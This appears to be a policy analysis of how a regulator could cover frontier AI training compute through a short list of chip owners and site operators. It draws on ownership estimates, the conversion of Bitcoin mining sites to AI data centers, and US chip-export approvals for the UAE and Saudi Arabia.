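Hardware makers could reduce the need for detectors by selling chips that are unsuitable for training. Some companies already market chips for inference, such as Amazon's Inferentia line. But marketing a chip for inference does not make it unsuitable for training, because training and inference consist largely of the same kind of arithmetic. The manufacturer would have to limit something that training needs more than inference does, such as fast links to many other chips.

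The important measurement for a chip like this is how much it would slow a determined user's training, rather than detector accuracy. None of the four detection studies measures that slowdown. The restriction would also have to survive attempts to remove it, and it could make the chip less useful for serving very large models.

If the restriction held, the exemption would be much safer than one based on how an operator says it uses its chips. An owner could move all its customers to inference-only chips and use all its other chips for training, but the rule would already cover those other chips. The exempt chips could still help with reinforcement learning by generating attempts. The approach would take years to matter, because most of the AI chips that companies own today can do both training and inference.

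### Cluster, site or whole fleet

The training cluster is the weakest unit a rule could cover. The operator controls the network links and software that determine its boundaries, and its purpose can change when a run ends. A rule covering only OpenAI's R&D compute at the end of 2025 would have left out about 870,000 H100e, enough for six reference runs, and a rule covering only final training runs would have left out far more.

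A site is easier to define. It has a fence, a power connection and an operator who can admit inspectors. If a rule covers every AI chip at a site, it still covers them when the operator switches some from inference to training. A per-site rule works less well for owners that spread their chips over several neighbouring sites, as Google does around Omaha. With a threshold of 145,000 H100e per site, an owner could build several sites just below it and connect them.

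The best basis for a rule is the whole fleet, meaning all the chips that one owner has. A company can't escape such a rule by moving work between buildings or by calling a cluster an inference cluster. The owner's fleet is also a better basis than the developer's, because a developer such as OpenAI rents from several companies and can change suppliers.

Regulators could cover a whole fleet without applying the same checks at every site. Owners could report the number and location of all their chips, which would reveal little about their customers. Regulators could then limit power meters, workload checks and network inspections to sites large enough for a frontier run, either alone or combined with other sites over fast links. If a company ran a customer-service chatbot at a small Microsoft site, Microsoft would report the chips, but no inspector would need to monitor what the company ran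 on them.

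## How much frontier training capacity a short list of operators would cover

If a rule applies to a company's whole fleet, the rule's coverage is the sum of the fleets of the companies on the list divided by the relevant total. This calculation starts with the five hyperscalers, then adds SpaceXAI, the larger neoclouds and Chinese companies. Chip holdings are for the end of 2025, the latest date in Epoch AI's ownership data, while the data on sites run to late 2026.

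### The inputs

| Holder | H100e | Status | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| World total | 20 million | Inferred from sales | May omit up to 10% of AI compute |
| Google | 5 million | Inferred | TPUs alone could be 3.1–4.5 million |
| Microsoft | 3.5 million | Inferred | Relies on analysts' estimates for 2024 |
| Amazon | 2.5 million | Partly disclosed | Its share of Nvidia's sales |
| Meta | 2.25 million | Inferred | Its purchases in 2025 |
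| Oracle | 1 million | Inferred | Only one analyst estimate, for 2024 |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 million | Mostly disclosed | 0.81–0.87 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.55 million | Measured at its sites | Leaves out most chips not yet running |
| Next 15 neoclouds | Below 0.85 million | Unknown | One outside estimate of their combined size |
| Chinese companies, official purchases | 1 million | Inferred | Huawei's output |
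| Chinese companies, smuggled chips | 0.66 million | Inferred | 0.29–1.6 million |
| Everyone else | At least 1.9 million | Unknown | Whatever remains |

Most of these figures are Epoch AI's. Those for Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle come from a press report on Epoch AI's data, reposted by longform.social. The figures for the five hyperscalers total about 14.2 million. CoreWeave says it is larger than the next 15 neoclouds combined, and the limit for those 15 assumes that it is comparing compute.

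An error in the estimate for a company on the list changes the list's share of capacity less than an equal error for a company not on it. If Amazon had a million H100e more than Epoch AI thinks, the hyperscalers' share would rise from 71% to about 72%. If the extra million belonged to companies not on the list, the share would fall to about 68%. Epoch AI is least confident in its *AI Chip Sales* estimates for Amazon's Trainium chips, but Amazon would be on any list, so errors in those estimates would have the smaller effect.

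Epoch AI has already made the more damaging kind of error. According to its *Changelog* (2026), until 15 April it overstated the world total by about a million H100e because it had not subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "other" category. This probably explains why an earlier edition put the hyperscalers' share at about two-thirds.

### Adding companies to the list

The next table shows what share a short list of operators would cover of all AI chips, of the surveyed sites large enough for the reference run, and of the compute that the five leading developers use.

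| Companies covered | All AI chips | Known large sites | Leading developers' use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hyperscalers | 71% | 19 of 25 | 77–91% |
| With SpaceXAI (6) | 74% | 21 of 25 | 86–100% |
| With CoreWeave (7) | 78% | 23 of 25 | Nearly all |
| With the next 15 neoclouds (22) | Up to 82% | 24 of 25 | Nearly all |
| With Chinese companies (up to 33) | Up to 91% | 24 of 25 | Nearly all |

The site column is the closest to a measurement, because Epoch AI's analysts examined the sites individually. It is based on the June 2026 data, with projections to the end of November, and on the assumption that Fluidstack, which has one of the sites, is among the 15 neoclouds. The only site still missing is DayOne Nusajaya in Malaysia, whose chip owner is unnamed and may be a company already on the list.

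Counting sites treats Colossus 2 as equal to one a tenth of its size, so it's worth checking the result by compute. The published figures for seven of the 23 sites that belong to the first seven companies add up to 5.76 million H100e. If the other 16 have only the minimum of 145,000 each, the total is 8.08 million. Lake Mariner (Fluidstack's site) and Nusajaya have about 0.78 million between them, so the seven companies would have at least

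8.08 ÷ (8.08 + 0.78) ≈ 91%

of the compute at these sites. Nobody knows the figure for large sites that the survey has missed.

The last column stops rising once the list includes CoreWeave, because the five developers rented little from anyone else in 2025. Adding Chinese companies doesn't raise it because Epoch AI's estimates don't include any Chinese developer.

The table has no separate row for state-backed projects because they overlap with the neoclouds. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold over 13 million H100e by the end of 2025, perhaps 9 million of them that year. Nvidia attributed 15% of its 2025 sales to "sovereign AI", which may have come to about 1.3 million H100e. Publicly owned scientific machines matter less, since El Capitan has less than a third of the chips the reference run needs.

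### Why 5.8 million leftover chips are not 40 training runs

The 29% of compute outside the hyperscalers came to about 5.8 million H100e at the end of 2025, enough for 40 reference runs of 145,000 H100e each.

Whether anyone off the list could do even one reference run depends on how the remaining chips are distributed. A list covering 97% of the world's chips would leave out 600,000 H100e, enough for four reference runs if a single company held them all in a few well-connected sites. A list covering only half might leave nobody able to do one, if every other owner had a few hundred chips and no way to combine them.

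The actual remainder is between these extremes. SpaceXAI and CoreWeave hold about a quarter of it, and Chinese companies hold another 29% if Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling is right. Nobody could assemble all 5.8 million H100e without the cooperation of Elon Musk, Chinese technology companies, buyers of smuggled chips and the US national laboratories. The realistic danger is that a developer gathers 145,000 H100e, or 2.5% of the remainder.

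Money wouldn't necessarily stop it. At $2 an hour, the rate Epoch AI uses for CoreWeave's older chips, the reference run would cost

145,000 × $2 × 2,400 hours ≈ $700 million.

Reflection AI's contract with SpaceX already costs about $500 million per 100 days.

Finding chips to rent would be harder. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that supply was tight and that rental prices had risen by about 30% during the year, most likely because of demand from OpenAI and Anthropic. CoreWeave's *Record Second Quarter Revenue and Revenue Backlog Highlight Unprecedented Demand* (2026) reported that customers had committed to a record amount of future spending. A newcomer would have to outbid existing customers or wait for their contracts to end. If demand for AI fell, chips would be easier to rent and owners would be less selective about their customers.

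The developer would also have to deal with many owners and sites. The next 15 neoclouds average at most 57,000 H100e each, so the developer would need the entire fleets of three average ones. Individual clusters are smaller. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), the investor Air Street Capital's tally of publicly known systems, includes a 13,800-chip cluster that the French developer Mistral has just brought into use. At about 2.5 H100e per chip, the reference run would need four such clusters and part of a fifth. Others in the tally, such as SK Telecom's in South Korea, have only about 1,000 chips. The tally is far from complete, since it lists only about 100,000 Grace-Blackwell chips in operation worldwide. It also lists 1.66 million that companies have announced but not begun installing, so a regulator who drew up a list from announcements would include many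 clusters that don't exist yet.

Smuggled chips seem to be even more scattered. One vendor told The New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time, and at 300 H100s per order, the reference run would take about 480 orders. But at least one alleged scheme was much larger. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers, which Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) converts to about 141,000 H100e, or about enough for one reference run. In the indictment, prosecutors explicitly claim that only $510 million worth reached China, and Epoch AI's account doesn't give the number of final buyers.

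Many of the chips are also poorly suited to training. Chinese companies legally bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20, which has little computing speed but a lot of memory for its class. According to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, their combined computing power is only 224,000 H100e. A developer would need about 970,000 H20s for the reference run, all exchanging results at every step.

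Inadequate network links are the one obstacle that neither money nor a merger would quickly remove. Epoch AI points out that small installations need less networking per chip, and a company that bought individual eight-chip servers had no reason to pay for links suited to a huge cluster. SpaceX reportedly had trouble connecting Colossus 1 to its other data centers, even though it controlled all of them. The known training runs split across data centers, at Google and OpenAI, used a few large sites.

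These obstacles mainly hinder pretraining. A list that left out small clusters would still miss compute that can help with reinforcement learning, though probably not enough to produce a frontier model from scratch.

### The largest holding left out

The size of the largest fleet outside the list limits what an uncovered company could train by itself, and it changes more from one step to the next than the percentages do.

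| Companies covered | Largest identified holding left out, end of 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hyperscalers | CoreWeave: 850,000 H100e, or 6 reference runs | SpaceXAI: 1.75 million, or 12 runs |
| With SpaceXAI | CoreWeave: 850,000, or 6 runs | CoreWeave: perhaps 1.6 million, or 11 runs |
| With CoreWeave | Megaspeed: perhaps 190,000, or 1 run | Anthropic: perhaps 1.4 million, or 9 runs |

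Adding SpaceXAI to the list in late 2026 raises coverage of all chips by only a few percentage points, but it closes the largest gap, which is slightly bigger than the one left by omitting CoreWeave. SpaceXAI's figure for late 2026 is the sum of Epoch AI's estimates for the two Colossus sites. CoreWeave's figure assumes that the company reaches its target of 1.7 gigawatts by the end of 2026, with the same compute per megawatt as in 2025.

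A list based on the best-known cloud companies would have missed Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that wouldn't be among the 15 US and European neoclouds. According to press reports cited by Epoch AI, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia located only about 86,000 of them. Epoch AI treats the other 50,000 as possibly diverted to China, though nobody has proved this. The chips Nvidia located amount to about 190,000 H100e if they are the same mix that Epoch AI assumes for the missing ones.

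Anthropic's figure depends on Broadcom delivering all the TPUs planned for 2026, which Epoch AI estimates at perhaps 10–20% of the year's TPU production. The legal owner may be a financing company rather than Anthropic. Either way, a regulator using the 2025 ownership data would miss a company that controls enough chips for nine reference runs. If Anthropic were added to the list, the largest known omission would probably be the unnamed owner at Nusajaya, where Epoch AI expected 490,000 H100e by October.

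### Chinese operators and the reach of US law

Some Chinese company may hold more compute than Megaspeed, but Epoch AI publishes only a total for China. That total is about 1.66 million H100e, counting official purchases and the median smuggling estimate. It could supply at most 11 companies with enough for the reference run, or 17 at the top of the smuggling range. Obvious candidates include Huawei, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Huawei's two surveyed sites, Horinger and Wuhu, together have about 134,000 H100e, slightly less than the reference run needs.

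The smuggling estimate is the weakest part of this total. Epoch AI's median estimate is 530,000 H100e based on chips that disappeared from legitimate supply chains, and 700,000 based on the black market inside China. The first estimate depends heavily on the share of smuggling that becomes public, which Epoch AI puts anywhere from 10% to 80%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

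ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, reaches a similar total with a different method. It estimates that China has access to 2.8 million H100e (90% range: 1.8 to 4.8 million). Legal imports account for about 460,000 of these, smuggled chips for 452,000, Chinese-made chips for 904,000 and chips rented abroad for just over a million. Without the rented chips, the total is about 1.8 million. The ChinaTalk and Epoch AI estimates are only partly independent, because ChinaTalk took many of its inputs from Epoch AI. ChinaTalk also counts about 200,000 H100e from smaller Chinese chipmakers that Epoch AI leaves out.

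A US regulator could put all these companies on a list, but most of their hardware is beyond its control. Half of the compute inside China comes from Chinese-made chips, which have no American seller to regulate. Smuggling chips into China breaks US law, but selling them there is legal. ChinaTalk notes that Nvidia wouldn't repair smuggled chips, which might make it harder to keep a large cluster running.

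The United States has the most influence over chips it hasn't yet approved for export. A rule introduced in January 2026 permits sales to China of chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200, with export licences reviewed case by case. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) that the rule could allow sales of up to a million chips. At one H100e each, a million chips would double China's official holdings and be enough for nearly seven reference runs. Washington could make licences conditional on reporting or location checks, but once the chips were in China, it could enforce those conditions mainly by refusing further sales.

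US law has a better chance of reaching the million or so H100e that Chinese companies rent abroad, because many of the owners are American or depend on American suppliers. The largest uncertainty in ChinaTalk's figure is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, involving ByteDance and Oracle. If Oracle owns the chips, a rule for the hyperscalers would cover them regardless of the customer. Current US export controls generally allow such rentals, and the four big American cloud companies declined to tell ChinaTalk how much of their compute serves Chinese customers.

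ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large training runs, because long distances cause delays. A reader commenting on the article disagrees and suggests that Chinese limits on exporting data are the bigger obstacle. The reader is probably right about distance, since it would slow a run split between Malaysia and China but not one entirely inside a Malaysian cluster.

The full list covers up to 91% of the world's AI chips on paper, but the operators within reach of the United States and its allies cover at most 82%. This gap did not yet exist for single large sites, because Epoch AI's survey had found no Chinese site large enough for the reference run. Having the Chinese companies on the list matters more for runs spread over several sites and for what those companies build next.

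### How much the result depends on the assumptions

| Assumption | Hyperscalers' share | Reference runs outside |
|---|---|---|
| Base case | 71% | 40 |
| Share 4 points lower | 67% | 45 |
| Share 4 points higher | 75% | 34 |
| Hyperscalers take two quarters to install chips, others one | 65% of running chips | 32 |
| Hyperscalers take one quarter, others two | 77% of running chips | 24 |
| Run needs 72,000 H100s (8-bit arithmetic) | 71% | 80 |
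| Run needs 193,000 H100s (30% utilisation) | 71% | 30 |
| Run needs 1 million H100s | 71% | 5 |

The four-point changes are illustrative and roughly the size of Epoch AI's own revision. Adding up the low ends of each company's interval would exaggerate the uncertainty, because much of it is shared across companies. Epoch AI explains that if Nvidia sold fewer chips than estimated, the estimates for all its customers are too high, but their shares barely change.

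Installation delays barely change the shares if every operator has the same delay. The two cases in the table apply different delays, using Epoch AI's figures of 16 million H100e running after one quarter and 12 million after two. The hyperscalers still have about two-thirds to three-quarters of running compute in these cases.

The size of the run matters much more. If frontier runs now take a million H100s, as the long-term trend would suggest, the leftover chips could supply only five such runs, and no identified company outside the hyperscalers had enough chips for one at the end of 2025. By late 2026, two surveyed sites had more than a million H100e: Colossus 2 and Stargate Abilene. A rule for the hyperscalers alone would cover only Abilene, which has 41% of the two sites' compute, while a rule that also included SpaceXAI would cover both sites.

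### Whether "a few dozen" is the right number

Covering the very largest training runs would take fewer than a few dozen operators. Every identified owner likely to have a million H100e by the end of 2026 is among eight companies: the five hyperscalers, SpaceXAI, CoreWeave and Anthropic. The estimates for CoreWeave and Anthropic depend on deliveries.

A list of a few dozen operators is about right for the reference run. Based on ownership totals, at most 37 companies, including Chinese ones, could have had enough chips for it at the end of 2025. The 26 places after CoreWeave in the full list add at most 13 percentage points of coverage, and many would go to companies too small for the run. These places are meant to cover future companies like Megaspeed, so a regulator should give them to any company that reaches the necessary size, even one it has never heard of.

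A few dozen operators is too few if the regulator also wants to stop slower runs. Up to 117 companies could have had the 40,000 H100s needed to finish the reference run in a year, and using 8-bit arithmetic would reduce the number of chips needed. The maximum number of companies also rises as the world's stock of chips grows, so a list that was long enough at the end of 2025 may already be too short for a run of the same size.

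## Bitcoin miners that became AI data-center landlords

Former Bitcoin miners are obvious candidates for the last places on a list of a few dozen operators. They ran large sites full of computers, and several have signed contracts to supply AI companies with hundreds of megawatts. Whether such a company adds a new chip owner to the list depends on who buys the chips in its buildings.

### Why miners converted

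Bitcoin miners run machines that make huge numbers of guesses at a numerical puzzle, and whoever finds a solution receives new bitcoins. Their chips do only that one calculation, so they can't run AI models. But the machines use so much electricity that miners spent years acquiring land, substations and grid connections.

Mining has become less profitable. BTC-ECHO's *Bitcoin gegen KI* (2026) reports that Riot Platforms, an American miner, produced 16% more bitcoins in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier but earned 28% less. Its revenue per bitcoin fell from about $114,000 to $71,000. After costs other than depreciation, it kept about $32,000 per bitcoin, down from $68,000. Riot has since leased 910 megawatts at its Corsicana site in Texas to an unnamed AI company for about $28 billion over 15 years. The average annual rent would be about four times what Riot now earns from mining,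 but Riot first has to pay for the buildings.

AI companies want the miners' sites because new grid connections take years. Basis Desk's *Bitcoin Miners Restructure Power and Evict Rigs for AI* (2026) calls this shortage of connections the main bottleneck for AI data centers. Microsoft pulled out of a project in Essex, England, after connection delays pushed its power supply into the 2030s, according to Mehraj's *Microsoft tightens oversight of neocloud data center projects, Bloomberg News reports*. Hut 8, by contrast, plans to finish an AI data center by the second quarter of 2027, using about 200 megawatts of power it already has connected.

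Hut 8 is clearing out mining machines. Its mining subsidiary, American Bitcoin, received notice to remove about 200 megawatts of equipment within 45 days, according to Coin Insider's *Hut 8 Signs $7.2 Billion AI Data Center Lease*. Hut 8 may pay American Bitcoin up to $460.7 million to end mining arrangements at four sites.

### What miners have to rebuild

A grid connection saves a developer more time than money. Core Scientific (2026), another former miner, paid about $233 million for land and power in Hunt County, Texas, where it expects about 430 megawatts. That is roughly $540,000 per megawatt. The company estimates that its next data centers will cost $11–12 million per megawatt to build, about twenty times as much.

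Most of that money pays for things a mine doesn't need. Mining machines can run in simple buildings with fans, while the newest AI racks produce so much heat in a small space that operators pipe liquid directly to the chips. A miner can shut down when electricity is expensive and lose only the income from those hours, but an AI tenant usually wants backup generators. Core Scientific is still working on the air permits for generators at two Texas sites, according to MarketBeat's *What Core Scientific (CORZ) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*.

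Networking is the least familiar part of the work for a miner. Mining machines work independently and exchange very little data, so a mine doesn't need the dense fibre links of an AI cluster. IREN, an Australian company that used to mine Bitcoin, had to delay part of a project for Microsoft in Childress, Texas, because Microsoft wanted a different network design. 聯合新聞網's *微軟砸數百億美元捧紅新雲端 如今退出部分建案 轉向擴建自家資料中心* reports that Bloomberg's sources described problems with the site's cabling. IREN's co-chief executive describes the change as a customer request.

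### Colocation and GPU clouds

Miners sell AI capacity in two ways. In colocation, the miner supplies a powered and cooled building, and the tenant installs its own chips. In a GPU cloud, the miner also owns the chips and rents out their computing power.

Running a GPU cloud requires far more capital than providing a building. IREN planned to spend about $5.8 billion on chips and related equipment for Microsoft, according to MarketBeat (2025). The contract covers 200 megawatts of IT power, so the hardware costs about $29 million per megawatt, more than twice Core Scientific's estimate for a building.

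Microsoft's contract with IREN is worth about $9.7 million per megawatt a year, compared with the roughly $1.6 million per megawatt that Core Scientific expects from its colocation tenants. But the contract lasts only five years, while colocation leases usually run for 10 to 18, so IREN has much less time to recover its costs.

### The main contracts

The terms for TeraWulf, Galaxy and Cipher are the ones the companies announced in 2025. The other rows are based on news from the second half of 2026.

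| Landlord and tenant | Megawatts | Contract value | Chip owner | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core Scientific and CoreWeave | 590 | About $10 billion | CoreWeave | 485 MW by September 2026, rest by early 2027 |
| Core Scientific, AMD and a neocloud | 529 | Over $14 billion | Presumably the tenants | Early 2027 to end of 2028 |
| IREN and Microsoft | 200 | $9.7 billion | IREN | 50 MW in August 2026, rest planned for early 2027 |
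| Cipher and Amazon | 300 | $5.5 billion | Amazon | Planned for 2026 |
| Cipher and Fluidstack | 207 | $3.8 billion | Probably Fluidstack | Planned from late 2026 |
| TeraWulf and Fluidstack | About 360 | $6.7 billion | Fluidstack | About 210 MW by October 2026 |
| Galaxy and CoreWeave | 526 | Over $15 billion | CoreWeave | Planned from 2026 |
| Hut 8 and an AI developer | About 200 | $7.2 billion | Presumably the tenant | Second quarter of 2027 |
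| Riot and an AI company | 910 | About $28 billion | Presumably the tenant | Not known |

Core Scientific has made the most documented progress. It was billing CoreWeave for 120 megawatts at the start of 2026 and for 485 by the end of September, across five campuses. It plans to stop mining by the end of the year.

The chipmaker AMD leases 377 megawatts from Core Scientific, according to *Core Scientific's $14bn AMD Deal Vindicates Its Rejection of CoreWeave*. An unnamed neocloud leases another 152 megawatts under the same deal, and AMD has the right to step in if that company defaults. AMD has also reserved about 1.9 gigawatts more but hasn't committed to leasing it.

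IREN delivered the first of four 50-megawatt blocks to Microsoft in August and then expected to deliver the other three by the end of the year (IREN, 2026). Its revenue target of more than $4 billion a year depends partly on those blocks, and it now plans to reach that target in January 2027 or possibly by the end of February (Kollmann, *IREN Stock Pops After Q1 AI Cloud Revenue Nearly Triples*).

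Cipher recorded its first revenue from AI leases in the third quarter and extended the lease at Barber Lake, the Texas site it built for Fluidstack, according to NewsBTC's *Cipher Digital Starts Booking HPC Lease Revenue as $9.1B Contract Takes Shape* (2026).

TeraWulf is the landlord at Lake Mariner in New York State, where Epoch AI lists the neocloud Fluidstack as the chip owner. The site's 293,000 H100e would draw about 210 megawatts if all the chips were Google's seventh-generation TPUs. Google guaranteed $3.2 billion of Fluidstack's obligations there and received rights to buy shares in TeraWulf. Google also guaranteed part of Fluidstack's rent at Barber Lake. The guarantees help the landlords borrow, since lenders can rely on Google if Fluidstack fails to pay.

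Galaxy, a cryptocurrency finance company, is converting its Helios mining site in Texas into an AI data center for CoreWeave. Hut 8's tenant is an undisclosed developer of advanced AI models. Hut 8's AI leases total about $35.4 billion, and the lease in the table is a fifth of that total.

### The miners' share of AI capacity

The nine contracts come to about 3.8 gigawatts. Riot has another 241 megawatts under lease. If Hut 8's other leases are worth as much per megawatt as its newest one, they add nearly 800 megawatts, bringing the total to about 4.8 gigawatts.

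Meta's Aiken site, which uses Nvidia's B300 chips, has about 1,140 H100e per megawatt. At that ratio, the nine contracts would support about 4.4 million H100e, or 14% of the roughly 32 million in operation worldwide, based on Epoch AI's September data. Some of the companies include electricity for cooling in their power figures, which makes this estimate too high. More efficient chips would raise the estimate. Much of the capacity won't open until 2027 or 2028. If the world's stock of AI chips doubles by then, the share would be about 7%.

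The miners' share of running compute is much smaller. Core Scientific's 485 megawatts probably hold about 485,000 H100e, assuming as much compute per megawatt as CoreWeave's whole fleet had at the end of 2025. IREN's first block for Microsoft adds about 57,000, and Lake Mariner has 293,000. Together that is about 835,000 H100e, or just under 3% of the world total. The true share is somewhat higher, because this total leaves out IREN's other customers and whatever Cipher and Galaxy had running.

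### Which contracts a short list would cover

All of the nine contracts except AMD's directly or indirectly involve a hyperscaler or an AI developer. Amazon and Microsoft are tenants or customers themselves, Google backs both Fluidstack leases, and the unnamed tenants of Hut 8 and Riot develop AI or work closely with it. CoreWeave, the tenant in two more contracts, rents mainly to companies such as Microsoft and OpenAI.

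A rule for chip owners would cover far fewer of them. If it applied to the seven listed owners (the five hyperscalers, SpaceXAI and CoreWeave), it would definitely cover only three of the nine.

| Chip owner | Megawatts | Share of the nine contracts |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave and Amazon | 1,416 | 37% |
| Fluidstack | 567 | 15% |
| AMD and an unnamed neocloud | 529 | 14% |
| IREN | 200 | 5% |
| Unnamed AI companies | 1,110 | 29% |

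The unnamed tenants matter most. At Aiken's ratio, Riot's 910 megawatts would hold about a million H100e, enough for seven reference runs. If the tenant is Google or Meta, a list of the largest owners already includes it. If it's a developer that used to rent its compute, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, the lease could make it a major chip owner for the first time. As with DayOne in Malaysia, a regulator could ask the landlord who the tenant is.

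AMD could also become a large holder of its own chips. Its 377 megawatts would support roughly 430,000 H100e, enough for three reference runs. Ownership estimates that follow chips from manufacturers to customers could easily miss chips that the manufacturer keeps.

IREN is the only former miner in the table that owns the chips, and a short list based on 2025 holdings would not have included it. Microsoft's four blocks would hold about 228,000 H100e, enough for 1.6 reference runs. IREN also wants to expand its AI cloud to 1.2 gigawatts, including cooling and other overheads, in 2027. If two-thirds of that power reached the computing hardware, IREN would have about 900,000 H100e, slightly more than CoreWeave owned at the end of 2025.

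Even at IREN, the legal owner and the company in control may differ. *IREN-Aktie springt zweistellig hoch* (2026) reports that IREN records its income from Microsoft's first block as lease revenue. Accountants generally treat a contract as a lease when the customer controls the use of a specific asset. A law that defined ownership by control might therefore treat Microsoft as the owner of these chips, even though IREN holds legal title.

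A rule for site operators would need to cover all seven landlords, including those that own no AI chips, but seven is still a manageable number. All seven are listed on US stock exchanges and nearly all their contracted sites are in the United States, so regulators can identify them and have legal authority over them. They also disclose power capacity and delivery dates in their filings, which a chip owner might not publish.

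A threshold applied to each site would be less reliable. CoreWeave's 590 megawatts at Core Scientific are spread across five campuses, an average of 118 megawatts, or about 118,000 H100e, per campus. An average campus would fall below the 145,000 H100e needed for the reference run, even though the five together have enough for four such runs.

### Default, debt and resale

If a colocation tenant goes bankrupt, the landlord keeps the building, but the chips belong to the tenant and its creditors. If a GPU cloud fails, its lenders may take the chips. A regulator therefore needs to know who has lent against the hardware as well as who owns it now.

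Core Scientific had $4.3 billion of long-term debt at the end of September, and its total liabilities of $7 billion exceeded its assets of $5.9 billion, according to its accounts. Some of those liabilities are warrants, whose value moves with the share price, so the company isn't necessarily close to default. But it depends heavily on rent from CoreWeave. If Core Scientific failed while CoreWeave kept paying, a new landlord could take over the buildings without any chips changing hands.

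IREN's debts pose a more direct risk to chip ownership. Its net debt rose from $216 million to about $4.4 billion in one quarter. It plans to invest another $15 billion by the end of June 2027 and has yet to raise $6 billion of that. It intended to borrow about $2.5 billion against the chips for Microsoft, which would give lenders a claim on those chips if IREN defaulted. Some customers reduce the need for debt by paying early. One unnamed customer is paying 90% of the cost of its chips in advance, according to *IREN Aktie*.

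Lenders that took over such a cluster could sell it whole or in parts. It is probably worth more whole, since the chips need liquid cooling and fast links that most buildings lack. A buyer of the whole cluster could acquire enough compute for the reference run in one purchase. Selling the racks separately would make a frontier run harder, but a regulator would have more owners to trace. Requiring owners and lenders to report large transfers would help in both cases.

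Many neoclouds may not last, so any list of them could soon be out of date. A recent industry study counted 323 of them, and shares in CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN fell by about half in a month, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Microsoft* (2026). The research firm Gartner estimates that 80% of neoclouds may merge or close by the end of 2030. If that applied to all 323, about 65 would remain. Mergers would concentrate ownership, while closures could put large numbers of used chips on the market.

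Customers can also change without a bankruptcy. Microsoft has become more cautious about neoclouds and is concentrating on its own data centers, while Anthropic and Google are buying more from neoclouds. When Microsoft declined to expand a project with Nscale in Texas, the robotics company Figure AI took some of the capacity. Microsoft's contract with IREN covers five years, after which IREN could rent the same chips to a developer that isn't on any regulator's list.

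## Conditions on chip sales to the UAE and Saudi Arabia

The United States already regulates some large chip buyers by name. Companies in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia plan data centers as big as the largest American ones. They depend on American chips, and the US government decides which companies can buy them. Its decisions since 2025 are a practical test of rules for a short list of named operators.

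The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the export controls. It sorts countries into groups that determine which sales need a licence. Group A:5 contains the closest US partners in export control. Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 contain countries that raise security concerns, including China, which is in D:5. When a sale needs a licence, the exporter applies to BIS, which can refuse, limit the quantity or attach conditions.

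### The agreements of May 2025 and the first approvals

The United States used to prohibit major chip exports to the Gulf because it feared the chips would end up in China, according to Wilkins's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined*. The policy changed after President Trump visited the region in May 2025. That visit produced a series of AI infrastructure agreements worth many billions of dollars, according to the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank.

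Press reports said the UAE planned to buy 500,000 advanced chips a year and described licences tied to reciprocal Emirati investment in the United States. These terms are less certain than the later approvals, because neither appears in the Commerce Department's 2025 announcement or its 2026 rule for the UAE. The rule does mention Emirati investment of over $1 trillion, but only as background.

On 19 November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised sales to G42, the UAE's main AI company, and Humain, an AI company then owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. The UAE's national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, controls G42. Each company could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to the department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Bloomberg Law's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) describes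 the limit as an amount of computing power, so a company that chose slower chips could presumably buy more of them.

### Converting the approvals into training capacity

The GB300 uses the same type of processor as the B300 chips at Meta's Aiken site, which Epoch AI counts as about 2.5 H100e each. Each company's limit was therefore

35,000 × 2.5 = 87,500 H100e,

or about 60% of the 145,000 needed for the reference run. That wouldn't have ruled out a run of this size. With all its chips in one cluster, either company could have finished in about 166 days instead of 100.

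The conversion to H100e depends on what Commerce meant by a GB300, because Nvidia also uses the name for a module containing two processors. If Commerce was counting modules, each company could have bought 175,000 H100e, more than the reference run needs. But the statement's phrase "Blackwell chips (GB300s)" suggests that Commerce was counting single processors.

The approvals were small compared with what both countries plan to build. G42 is developing Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster on a campus in Abu Dhabi that may eventually reach 5 gigawatts. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that Humain is buying about 6,000 B300s that need 14 megawatts, or 2.3 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, 1 gigawatt would run about 430,000 chips. The Middle East Institute uses a round figure of 500,000.

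| Approval or plan | Chips | H100e | Reference runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 approval, per company | 35,000 | 87,500 | 0.6 |
| Stargate UAE, first 200 MW | 86,000–100,000 | 210,000–250,000 | 1.5–1.7 |
| Stargate UAE, full 1 GW | 430,000–500,000 | 1.1–1.25 million | 7–9 |
| Reported UAE purchases, per year | 500,000 | 1.25 million | 9 |
| Humain's planned purchases | 600,000 | 1.5 million | 10 |

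All the rows assume chips like the B300. Newer chips would raise the H100e figures, and the Stargate figures would be lower if the gigawatt includes electricity for cooling.

The first part of Stargate UAE would be enough by itself for the reference run. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) reported in late October that G42 expected this part to start operating before the end of the year. The full gigawatt would be about the size of Stargate Abilene in Texas. G42 and its American partners would have needed many more licences from BIS to fill it with chips under the 2025 terms.

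### Licence-free access for named companies in the UAE

BIS removed that need with a new rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), which took effect on 10 July 2026 and moved the UAE from group D:4 to group A:5.

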